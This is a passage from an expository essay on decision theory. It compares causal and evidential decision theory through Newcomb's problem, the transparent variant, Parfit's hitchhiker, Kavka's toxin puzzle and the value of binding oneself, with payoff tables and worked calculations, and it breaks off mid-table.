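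Eva's later self will buy the box because she follows EDT, the theory under examination, so we can't just say that Eva was unlucky in her partner, as we would if the later self were a stranger. Wells's finding is therefore damaging, because someone who follows EDT throughout foreseeably ends up with less than if she had ignored it once, even though nobody has put less money in her box. But Wells hasn't found any single choice at which a causalist in Eva's position, with Eva's expectations, would have done better.

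Weatherson thinks that Ahmed's complaint proves too much, because the two parties in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs: the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. If this kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, the argument from wealth fails in the case its defenders designed it for. An evidentialist can reply that one-boxers and two-boxers agree about how likely the million is *given* each choice, and those are the only probabilities that EDT uses. Eva and Casey, however, disagree even about what will happen given that they look at the light.

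Weatherson also describes a game that is supposed to avoid the complaint. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed, having already predicted what she would announce on heads and what she would announce on tails.

| Coin and announcement | The demon guesses heads | The demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
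| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everybody announces Up on heads. On tails, EDT recommends Down, because a player who announces Down almost certainly faces a demon who expected it and will guess tails, which pays her 44. An EDT follower averages 42 over the whole game. A follower of one version of CDT also announces Up on tails, so the demon learns nothing from her announcements and guesses at random. She averages 127.

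The gap comes entirely from the games in which the coin lands heads. On tails the follower of EDT does better, getting 44 against her rival's average of 34. On heads both players announce Up, but she gets 40 while her rival averages 220, because the demon expected them to choose differently on tails. Since she gets less when both make the same choice, their opportunities were unequal by Wells's standard, and the game is no better than Newcomb's problem as a test of who chose well. Weatherson can accept this, because he wants to discredit all such comparisons, whichever theory they favour.

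### What was available to Professor Causey

If two people have the same opportunities, the same outcomes are available to both. Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) features two professors whose behaviour makes it hard to say what "available" means.

Professor Causey, a causalist, works in a building with peculiar electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether he will put a finger in it. It then selects one of two programs:

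| | It predicted a touch | It predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| He touches it | A shock | A pleasing melody |
| He does not touch it | A slightly worse shock, delivered remotely | Nothing |

Causey sticks his finger in every outlet he passes, because touching is better in both columns of the payoff table. He gets a shock every time, and nobody has ever heard the melody. His visitor, Ms Neutra, walks past the outlets and nothing happens to her.

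Elga mentions a reply on Causey's behalf, that all the outcomes typically available to someone like him involve a shock and he chose the milder one. This is true if we hold fixed the program that the outlet is already running when he bends down. But Elga notes that an opponent can use another notion of an available outcome. Almost everyone who walks past an outlet, including the freshmen and the cats, does so unharmed, and Causey could have walked past too, so in this sense he had a choice between a shock and no shock.

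The second scene weakens the case for siding with the cats. Professor Evidentia takes out a stun gun and tells Neutra that she is about to shock her for her own good. Last week a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted that she would not, it caused Neutra to get twenty shocks last week. Evidentia reasons that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. But Neutra clearly remembers getting no shocks last week, so from her point of view the total can only be zero or one.

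When Neutra tries to tell her this, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and sings. If she knew what had happened last week, she would see no point in firing, whatever the answer was. But not firing would be strong evidence that Neutra had already suffered twenty shocks, so Evidentia thinks it kinder not to know. They then learn that the device scanned Neutra by mistake, and that Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that a kind and rational person would shock her, but she hopes that Neutra won't.

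Most people will feel, as Neutra does, that both professors are out of their minds. Elga argues that the two choices differ only in superficial details. Someone who thinks Causey should have left the outlets alone, because people who do so don't get shocked, ought to approve of the stun gun, because people whom Evidentia shocks don't get the twenty. Someone who thinks Evidentia can't change what happened last week ought to agree that Causey can't change the outlet's program. Elga suspects that the details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases. For example, we may not quite believe that the outlets are unusual, and under either theory, anyone who doubts it enough should keep his fingers out of them.

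### Opportunities that somebody else controls

Ahmed uses examples of a kind that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In one, Jones votes by pressing a button, M for McCain or O for Obama. Without his knowledge, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a chip in his brain. The chip detects a pattern that always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to press M. If the pattern appears, Black will make him choose Obama. It never appears, Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

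Suppose next that Black leaves Jones's choice alone and tampers with the voting machine instead, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama if the pattern appears. By the same reasoning, Jones can press M but can't record a vote for McCain. In a version with money instead of votes, pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black makes either button pay an extra $1 million. Jones knows all this, presses O, and gets $1,000.

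This is a Newcomb problem, in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. If Black's control took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain, it also took away any opportunity to press M without getting the million. But Jones could have pressed M, so he had an opportunity to get the million and can't use Lewis's excuse.

A causalist can escape by defining your opportunities as whatever would have happened if you had chosen differently, with everything your choice doesn't cause held fixed. Ahmed calls these C-opportunities. When Jones pressed O, the pattern hadn't appeared, so pressing M would have got him nothing. But then the causalist has to say that Jones could have voted for McCain in the original story too, since the pattern hadn't appeared there either and Black wasn't interfering. Ahmed accepts that this position is consistent. He claims only that nobody can keep both the usual verdict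 about Frankfurt's examples and Lewis's excuse. Anyone who never shared the usual verdict loses nothing by rejecting it. The argument still shows that people sometimes use "opportunity" in a sense in which a two-boxer did have a chance at the million, so a causalist can't rely on the ordinary meaning of the word.

### What the test can settle

Both sides need a test for whether two people had the same opportunities. In Gallow's dialogue, a contestant, Fred, sees $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another and takes only the $100. The one-boxer Erica, whose first cup is empty, takes both cups and gets $10. She denies that Fred's extra money shows he chose better, because he faced a different choice. She says two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By this standard, she and the two-boxer Chloe faced the same choice in Newcomb's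 problem. Erica says she made her own opportunities by deciding to one-box. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made all his predictions for a long series of games before the first one began, so Erica's opportunities would have been fixed before she decided anything.

Schwarz compares the standards directly. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose, while Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside their control. Defenders of FDT treat even a person who sees a million in a transparent box and a person who sees an empty one as facing relevantly the same situation. Each standard gives its own result:

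| What two people must share to face the same choice | Who does better when the second box is opaque | Who does better when both boxes are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| What they know when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Every relevant fact outside their control | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| The general description of the problem | One-boxers | One-boxers |

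Comparing wealth can therefore settle a dispute when the parties' standards give the same result, as Ahmed's and Schwarz's do for Watson and Dudley. Both standards also rule out comparing Blue with Green. In Newcomb's problem the standards give different results, so you have to decide what to hold fixed before you can say whether the rich and the poor had the same opportunities.

Wells's problem shows that "outside her control" needs explaining too. When Eva decides whether to pay the fee, her choice after seeing the light is up to her in the sense that she will be the one who makes it. But it is also outside her control in the sense that only paying $2,000 now will stop her from buying the box. If the later choice counts as hers, she and Casey had the same opportunities and she wasted them. If it counts as part of her situation, she made the best of a worse situation than Casey's.

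## Scoring single acts or scoring whole theories

In Wells's problem, EDT does badly if we score it by what happens to someone who follows it throughout, even though we find no fault with it when we score Eva's choices one at a time. The argument from wealth also moves between these two levels. Its premise is about how one-boxers and two-boxers fare, and its conclusion is about a single act.

### Decision theories on trial

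Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes to study decision theories the way researchers study medicines. A researcher gives a treatment to some patients and not others, controls for everything else that might affect the disease, and sees who recovers. Greene wants to vary something about how people decide and see who ends up with more of what they value. His are thought experiments, because the description of a decision problem already determines the results.

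Decision theorists normally start from axioms that seem compelling and accept whatever follows. Defenders of what Greene calls "success-first" theories, among them David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, look at results first and work out the principles afterwards. Greene's example of this approach is the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and both win a prize if they agree. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

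It isn't obvious, though, whether the counterpart of the medicine should be the act of taking one box or the theory that leads people to take one box. Greene thinks that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about which of these to vary, and that the usual debate over the right formula for expected utility distracts from this question.

### When you can see the million

The difference is easiest to see in the *transparent Newcomb problem*, in which you can see into both boxes before you choose. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor put the million in the second box if and only if he predicted that you would take only that box on seeing the million there. Greene's doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), describes a version without boxes. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He tells you that last Friday he paid $1,000,000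 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Before answering, you check your balance on your phone.

CDT tells you to take the $1,000, and so does EDT once you know what is in the account, so followers of both theories usually find no million there. Greene infers that evidentialists can't defend their theory by pointing to how rich they get in the original problem, because someone who refuses the $1,000 even in this version can ask them why they aren't rich.

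Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of people, whichever way they would choose on seeing the million. Compare 100 people who always refuse the $1,000 with 100 who always take it:

| | Those who see the million | Those who see an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who always refuse the $1,000 | 99 people, with $1,000,000 each | 1 person, with nothing | $990,000 |
| People who always take the $1,000 | 1 person, with $1,001,000 | 99 people, with $1,000 each | $11,000 |

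People who take the $1,000 do better in both columns but are $979,000 poorer on average. Wells's light produced the same kind of reversal. The most profitable rule is to refuse the $1,000 when you see the million and take it when you see an empty box, which adds $10 to the average in the first row.

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), a mathematical treatment of EDT, concludes instead that EDT recommends one-boxing in the transparent problem too. The disagreement must come from how one models the problem. If the agent is certain of what she sees and two-boxing remains possible, Jeffrey's formula favours two-boxing by $1,000. If the predictor can't be wrong, two-boxing in front of a full box has a probability of zero, so the formula leaves its value undefined.

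Greene argues that ordinary life is full of milder versions of this strange problem. For example, your crops are ready next week and your neighbour's a week later. He will help you if he predicts that you will help him. When your turn comes, you already know whether he helped, and helping him would take a day's work and gain you nothing. If his predictions are at all accurate, people who would return the favour get more help than people who wouldn't.

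### Three experiments

In the first of Greene's experiments, we reason as a causalist does, varying the act and holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction. Everyone who takes the $1,000 then has $1,000 more than she would have had otherwise, whether or not she can see into the box.

The second experiment also varies the act, but holds fixed only the facts that the act gives no evidence about. When the box is opaque, the act is evidence about the prediction, so we let the prediction vary with the act, and one-boxers get far more money. When the box is transparent, the agent already knows what it holds, so her act gives her no evidence about its contents. We therefore compare people who have seen the same contents, and among them two-boxers get $1,000 more. The experiment measures a correlation instead of an effect, but Greene points out that this is unlikely to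 bother an evidentialist.

In the third experiment, we vary the theory. We imagine people who have adopted different decision theories, let an accurate predictor assess each of them, and see how much money they leave with. Those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1,000,000, and those whose theory recommends two-boxing usually get $1,000.

| What we vary | What we do with the prediction | Winner when the box is opaque | Winner when it is transparent |
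|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Hold it fixed | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The act | Leave it free, unless the agent already knows it | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| The theory | Let it respond to the theory | One-boxing | One-boxing |

Schwarz found the same pattern of winners when he compared three standards for when two people face the same choice. Greene adds that the third experiment, like the first, measures only causes and effects. So he thinks a causalist could become a one-boxer and still care about effects, provided she looks at the effects of having a theory.

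Greene also argues against the mixed verdicts in the second row. Someone facing the opaque box knows that it is either full or empty, and that nothing she does now will change the contents. She also knows that EDT would tell her to take both boxes if she learned that it was full, and would tell her the same if she learned that it was empty. Greene therefore doubts that refusing the $1,000 can be better, and concludes that a satisfactory theory must give the same advice in both versions. This is a form of the dominance argument, and an evidentialist already rejects dominance reasoning when her act is evidence about the state. But the argument is a problem for anyone who finds EDT attractive only because it makes people rich, since that reason would support one-boxing in both versions.

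### From beliefs to average winnings

Experiments of this kind face an obvious difficulty because their results depend on the facts, while what it is rational to do depends on what the agent believes. Nozick stipulates only that you trust the predictor, so nothing follows about how much money one-boxers actually make.

Greene calls this the largest obstacle to his approach. He answers it with what he calls an *experimental resolution* of the agent's beliefs, which takes three steps:

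1. Describe everything in the agent's beliefs that bears on the decision, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what.
2. Construct an imaginary situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her probabilities match the real chances.
3. Work out how well people who differ in their acts, or in their theories, do on average in that situation.

People who say that one-boxers are richer have done this without noticing, since they assume that the predictor is as accurate as the agent thinks. Some problems may have no such resolution. Greene doesn't think this matters for the problems that do have one, just as a rule for deciding when you don't know the probabilities doesn't apply when you do.

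He applies the method to the Smoking Lesion. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she believes that smokers get lung cancer more often only because a condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. In the resolution, some share of the population develops the condition through a process that neither Susan's choice nor her decision theory affects. People whose theory recommends against smoking therefore get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure. So if we score theories by their effects, we should smoke in this case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends smoking, but it also recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box but seems to recommend against smoking, although some evidentialists deny this.

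Scoring single acts and scoring whole theories can give different results on whether to pay a dollar. In a case of Ahmed's that Greene discusses, Death has predicted which of two cities you will go to and is waiting for you there. For $1 you can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict the coin. Nearly everyone who refuses the coin dies, and half of those who pay for it survive, so a theory that recommends paying scores much better. But going to a city because of the coin toss seems to have the same effects as going there without it, so the single act of paying seems to score worse by a dollar. Greene mentions that a causalist might avoid this conflict by saying that she is choosing between two methods of breaking a tie, only one of which Death can foresee.

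### Why vary the theory?

Greene scores theories mainly because it seems odd for rationality to hold anyone back. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can keep a person from getting what she wants. If we remove these differences, he suggests, the people who do best should be the most rational. An experimental resolution removes them by giving everyone accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and by averaging over many trials. Followers of CDT still do badly in Newcomb's problem under these conditions, so anyone who scores acts must accept that rationality can be a handicap.

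He asks only that causalists admit this without the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality. He doesn't claim that it is incoherent. Greene gives the example of a causalist who would feel so guilty about taking the money that CDT tells her to refuse it. The predictor pays her too, and she is rational by the causalist's own standards. Another excuse is that the situation punishes causalists for being unable to bind themselves in advance. Binding would help them, but so would enough charm to talk the predictor into paying, and nobody would say that the situation punishes them for a lack of charm.

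This rebuts the excuses, but it doesn't show that rationality is never a handicap. Lewis, for one, was willing to say that it sometimes is.

Greene starts the trial at the point when the agent can adopt a decision theory, because a later start would leave out some of the theory's effects. If the predictor made his prediction before she was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides. But he concludes that Susan should smoke because her theory has no effect on the condition that causes cancer, and the same reasoning suggests that an agent whose theory has no effect on the prediction should take both boxes. Whether to one-box would therefore depend on whether the prediction responds to the agent's theory. Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't specify this, and the predictor's accuracy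 alone doesn't settle it.

### Making a whole population follow one theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a measure that makes this condition exact. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow a single decision theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and who wants to know which theory to promote. The score of a theory d is

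E(U(d)) = the average utility if everyone in the population followed d.

Sjölander first shows what follows from two assumptions:

- **Correct beliefs.** Whatever a theory tells its followers to calculate, their beliefs give them the right answer.
- **No side effects.** A theory affects its followers' utility only through the acts that they choose.

Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and Sjölander's own *personal decision theory* (PDT) scores at least as well as any other theory. In his version of CDT, an agent chooses the act with the best average effect in the population, while in PDT she chooses the act she expects to be best for her in particular. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be worse off, and that everyone scores 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. The average score is then 0.7 if everyone follows CDT, because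 everyone smokes, and 1 if everyone follows PDT.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because under the first assumption a follower of PDT knows exactly what she would get from each act. Most causalists would also let an agent use what she knows about herself, so the version of CDT that loses here is narrower than the one they defend.

The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem whenever a change of theory changes the prediction. The theory then affects how much money its followers get in some way other than through their acts. Sjölander keeps the first assumption and adds that if two theories lead everybody to make the same choice, the predictor expects two-boxing equally often under both.

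Let x be the small sum and z the large one. A population that follows theory d then averages

E(U(d)) = x × (the share who two-box) + z × (1 − the share whom the predictor expects to two-box).

Followers of CDT and PDT all take both boxes. Sjölander's sentence introducing this result says "CDT or EDT", but that is a slip, since the equation under it has CDT and PDT. Followers of EDT all take one box, provided that the predictor is accurate enough in the existing population. Write c for the share whom the predictor would expect to two-box if everyone followed CDT, and e for the share if everyone followed EDT. Then:

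- CDT scores x + z(1 − c).
- EDT scores z(1 − e).
- CDT's lead over EDT is therefore x − z(c − e).

CDT beats EDT exactly when c − e is less than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual payoffs. If following CDT instead of EDT raises the predicted rate of two-boxing by 0.5, CDT's followers gain $1,000 from the small box but lose an average of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 from the large one, so EDT is ahead by $499,000. If the rate rises by only 0.0005, they lose an average of $500 from the large box, and CDT is ahead by $500.

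| Shift in the predicted rate of two-boxing | CDT's lead over EDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$499,000 |
| 1 | −$999,000 |

A predictor can be accurate without this shift, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that half the population one-boxes and half two-boxes, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group because he looks at their education, which happens to correlate with their choices. If the policymaker converts everyone to EDT, everyone takes one box, but nobody's education has changed, so the predictor still expects half of them to take both. They average $500,000, whereas they would have averaged $501,000 if she had converted everyone to CDT. The followers of EDT have correct beliefs in Sjölander's sense, because they are right about the population as it was before the policymaker intervened, but her intervention destroys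 the correlation they rely on.

A predictor who watches people's eye movements or brain activity might do better, because a person's decision theory could affect these things, and his predictions could then change with the theory. EDT could then easily come out ahead, since a shift of just over one in a thousand is enough. Greene says it follows from the meaning of an accurate predictor that people with a one-boxing theory get rich. That is true if "accurate" means that the predictor would still be right after people changed their theories, but not if it means only that he has been right so far.

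Sjölander also considers theories that tell people to two-box with some probability p. Raising p gets them the small sum more often but may lead the predictor to expect two-boxing more often. If the predictor's expectation always rises by less than x/z for each unit of p, certain two-boxing is best, and if it always rises by more, certain one-boxing is best. If it rises by less at some values of p and by more at others, Sjölander recommends the p at which the rise is exactly x/z. This is right only if the expectation rises more and more steeply as p increases. If it levels off, that p gives the lowest average payoff. Such theories have little application in Nozick's original story, because the predictor there puts nothing in the box for anyone it expects to decide at random.

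### A good theory to have

A causalist can accept all these scores. Adopting a theory can have effects, so CDT would recommend adopting a one-boxing theory before the prediction if you could do so with no downside. Sjölander's measure even values the policymaker's options by their effects, as CDT would. But when you stand in front of the boxes, the prediction has already been made. The benefits of having a theory don't show that every act it recommends is rational.

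Greene gets from theories to acts with the principle that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the resolution. People who score acts hold instead that the rational act is the one that itself does best. We can use the experiments to work out what follows from each principle, but not to decide which to accept.

A critic might turn the comparison with medicine against Greene. A doctor who knows that a drug did best in a trial will still withhold it from a patient who is allergic to it, because the trial supported giving it to patients about whom she knew nothing more. Someone looking at a full transparent box likewise knows more than the average person who enters the game. She knows that refusing the $1,000 will now gain her nothing. Greene could reply that patients don't become allergic because their doctor is willing to make exceptions, whereas people who would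 make an exception on seeing the million rarely get to see it. This is a fair point about the comparison and a good reason to want to be someone who makes no exceptions, but the person who sees the million still gains nothing by refusing the $1,000.

Derek Parfit gives a harsher example, which Greene discusses at length. Two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb. He makes the other work for him by threatening to blow them both up, and he reliably carries out his threats. The victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. The bomber can tell, so he no longer gains anything by threatening him. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. If the victim refuses, both will die. Ignoring threats may well have been the best policy, but it seems mad to die for a coconut. Parfit thinks that refusing would be irrational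 even if it was rational to become someone who would refuse.

Greene answers that we should be wary of such intuitions because they are strongest when we "zoom in" on a frightening moment. To show how things look when we zoom out, he imagines engineers choosing between two decision procedures for a robot whose program anyone can read. If the robot always picks the best act available at the time, it will fail at everything and end up as scrap, but it will do well with the other procedure. Greene expects us to call the second robot more rational.

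The engineers do have good reason to install the second procedure, but they are choosing before anyone has made a prediction about the robot, and at that point Parfit would agree with them. Their choice shows which procedure is good to have, which nobody disputed. Greene is more persuasive when he says that vivid cases may mislead us. Refusing $1,000 when you can see your million is much less shocking than dying for a coconut, although in both cases you knowingly take the worse of the outcomes still open to you. But the one-boxer's policy has already earned the million, while the victim's policy has failed him this time.

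Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* discusses the more general claim that a procedure for choosing is rational if and only if it brings success. The philosopher David Velleman raises a serious objection. He holds that we discover which procedure is rational, as we discover other truths, rather than choose it. If so, the benefits of accepting a procedure are the wrong kind of evidence that it is rational. A Russian under Stalin might have been safer believing everything the party said, but that would have been no reason to think the party was right.

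Gauthier denies that acts are like beliefs in this respect, since success is what we act for. Verbeek answers that success should be to acts what truth is to beliefs, and a well-supported belief can still be false. He concludes that bringing success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational. He still holds that you shouldn't do something, or think it rational, once you realise it leads to failure. By that test, Parfit's victim should hand over the coconut. The test is harder to apply to someone who can see the million, because she gets it whether or not she refuses the $1,000. Refusing is a failure only compared with the $1,001,000 she could have taken.

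## Choosing an act, a plan or a disposition

The islander who ignores threats made himself into that kind of person before the threat came. The woman can see her million because she was already someone who would refuse the $1,000. Neither could have got into that position by choosing well at the last moment. What an agent can win therefore depends on what she can choose. Philosophers disagree about whether she can choose only her present act, or also a plan for later, or even the kind of person she is.

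### A lift out of the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, who will take him home for a large reward that he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he is never *self-denying*, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward will be worse for him than keeping the money. He knows that he won't pay, so he can't convince the driver that he will, and he spends the night in the desert.

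*Parfit’s Hitchhiker*, an online reference entry, describes a version with a price of $1,000, a driver who reads faces and a traveller whose life is at stake. If the traveller values his life at $1,000,000, the case is much like the transparent Newcomb problem, with arriving in the city in place of seeing the million. Suppose the driver is right about 99% of people, whether or not they would pay:

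- People who would pay average 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010.
- People who would not pay average 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The driver doesn't need to be this good. Anything noticeably better than a coin flip makes it more profitable to be someone who pays.

Someone who chooses act by act belongs to the second group. A follower of CDT keeps her money when she reaches the city, because nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. A follower of EDT also keeps hers, because she already knows she is safe. Both could have foreseen this when they met the driver.

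Deciding to pay while still in the desert would save the traveller, but Parfit argues that he can't do it: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If the traveller can decide to pay, he must believe that he will act against his own interest when he gets home, and so that he isn't the person the story describes. Wanting the lift doesn't give him the disposition he needs to get it.

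### A million dollars for an intention

In the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, the reward depends on a state of mind. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes the original. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and you are free to change your mind after the money arrives.

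An agent who chooses act by act gets nothing. By the afternoon, drinking can bring her only a day of pain, so she won't drink. She knows this at midnight, and she can't intend to do something she is sure she won't do. If the billionaire had required her to drink the toxin, rather than only to intend to, she would have drunk it and won the million, even though those terms look less generous.

Somers doubts that there is much of a puzzle here, because an intention is a plan and plans can change. Someone who is hit by a car on the way to dinner still intended to arrive on time. He also thinks a person might get herself to form the intention, for example by convincing herself that the billionaire is lying about her freedom to back out. But the dinner example differs from the puzzle because the diner didn't expect to be hit, while a person who expects to back out has at most a wish to intend.

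One of Somers's readers suggests signing a contract to give a million dollars to a charity you dislike if you don't drink. This would work because it makes drinking the better act when the time comes, but it also changes the problem. Kavka excluded such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concludes that the resulting action is irrational and so of no use to a rational player.

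### Rational irrationality

Parfit responds by assessing what a person does separately from what she causes herself to become. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's ultimate aim is that her own life go as well as possible, and it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. So it is irrational for her to pay the driver after getting home, but it is rational to make herself into someone who would pay, if she can, because such a person gets the lift.

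Parfit's most extreme example is named after Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens a man and orders him to open his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, so threats can't move him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. This difference doesn't depend on anyone reading minds. Another of Parfit's examples is Kate, a novelist who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. The overwork makes her less happy, but if she cared less, her work would bore her and she would be unhappier still.

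Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory isn't defective just because people who conform to it do badly by its own standard. The theory gives people the aim of a good life, not the further aim of being rational. If Kate would be worse off with the perfectly rational disposition, then by the theory's standard she should avoid it. If she could change and doesn't, the bad result is no more a criticism of the theory than a patient's death is a criticism of her doctor when she ignored his advice to move to a healthier climate.

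This is a good defence when the person can change. It is little help to a traveller who is already in the desert and has no drug. If he does get home and pay, he also has to accept, oddly, that he is doing something he considers irrational.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman on keeping to a plan

David Gauthier thinks that the traveller who pays needn't accept this description. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he calls a disposition rational if and only if the person who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He also counts an act as rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Since being disposed to pay gets you the lift, paying is rational on this view. A traveller who believes this can honestly promise to pay without drugging himself first. According to Somers, Gauthier took a similar view of the toxin, holding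 that the commitment that made the intention possible also commits you to drinking.

The coconut case counts against this view, because the islander would die for a disposition that has just failed him. Greene reports that in the 1990s Gauthier came to hold instead that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Under this rule, the traveller still pays, because being home and poorer is better than being in the desert, but the islander now hands over the coconut, because servitude is better than death.

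Gauthier's revised rule no longer wins in some cases. Suppose a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, and its enemy attacks anyway. Retaliating would now leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat, so the revised rule forbids it. An enemy who can foresee this has no reason to fear the threat. The revised rule also raises a problem for the traveller once he is home. He is better off paying than he would be if he had never promised, but he would be better off still if he kept the money, and nothing now prevents that. Gauthier has to explain why the traveller should act on the first comparison rather than the second.

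For Edward McClennen, the explanation is the agent's own resolve. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he describes a *resolute* chooser, who works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve even when she would otherwise prefer something else. He presents this as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". A resolute traveller gets home and avoids any losses that binding herself in advance would have involved.

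However, resolve doesn't help someone who had no warning. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, you hear about the predictor only after he has made his prediction. Greene points out that a resolute chooser has then had no chance to make a resolution, so she takes both boxes like a follower of CDT. McClennen could accept this, since nobody can keep a resolution she never made. But he would then have to give up the argument from wealth in Newcomb's problem, the case it was devised for.

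Michael Bratman points out that intentions are useful because they settle questions in advance, which lets us coordinate with other people and with ourselves. They couldn't do this if we reopened every question whenever it came to mind. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that a person can reasonably keep an intention without reconsidering it if her habits about when to reconsider serve her well overall.

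In a later essay, "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", Bratman deals with people who do reconsider. He thinks, roughly, that you should stick to a plan if you would be glad at the end that you had, and would regret having abandoned it. A pianist who has planned to drink no wine before a performance should therefore refuse the glass she now wants. But a person who drank the toxin would wish afterwards that she hadn't, so Bratman thinks she shouldn't drink it. The same test seems to let the traveller keep his money, since the next day he would be better off for not having paid.

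Bratman's planner gets the benefits of self-control but neither the million nor, it seems, the lift. Gauthier would count this against the view. Bratman can answer that a clear-headed planner could never have won the million, because she could see in advance that she would have no reason to drink. This answer is plausible for the toxin but harder to accept for the lift, because many people keep promises to strangers and would expect to be believed.

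### What the power to bind is worth

Each of these writers offers a reason why a person might carry out her earlier plan. A simpler way to make sure she does is for her to bind herself, so that she has no later choice to make. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) use a story about Eve and an apple to show how much can depend on binding.

Satan has cut the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She enjoys every piece, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) assigns a value of 1/2 to the first piece, 1/4 to the second, and so on, and −10 to expulsion.

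Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't prevent the loss of 10. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one won't cause that loss. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none.

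A provisional plan doesn't help Eve. If she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will find when she gets there that one more would be better. She needs an extremely reliable way to bind herself, because if she has even a tiny independent chance of giving in at each later piece, and that chance never shrinks, she is practically certain to give in infinitely often. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, note that someone in Eve's position is as open to exploitation as a person with circular preferences, although her preferences show no obvious defect.

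Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's reasoning is faultless. People in situations like hers are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". A person who can't bind herself lacks something useful, like a person without a car, and may lose a lot of money as a result.

In Newcomb's problem we can calculate how much. Suppose a follower of CDT hears about the game before the prediction is made and can buy a device that will make her take only the opaque box. The predictor will notice the device, and he is 99% accurate for people with and without it.

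With the device, she can expect the one-boxers' average of $990,000. Without it, she will take both boxes and can expect the two-boxers' average of $11,000. The device is therefore worth $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to her, and if her utility is proportional to money, she should pay any price below that. Buying the device in advance causes the whole gain because it affects the prediction, whereas a two-boxer already facing the boxes would not gain this sum by switching. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction.

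The device's value depends on when she is offered it. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the device would only make her leave $1,000 behind, and she should pay up to $1,000 to avoid it. If she thinks there is a chance r that he hasn't made the prediction yet, a free device is worth r × $979,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000, so she should accept it if r is more than 1 in 980.

| Who plays | What she takes | Average winnings, less the price of binding |
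|---|---|---|
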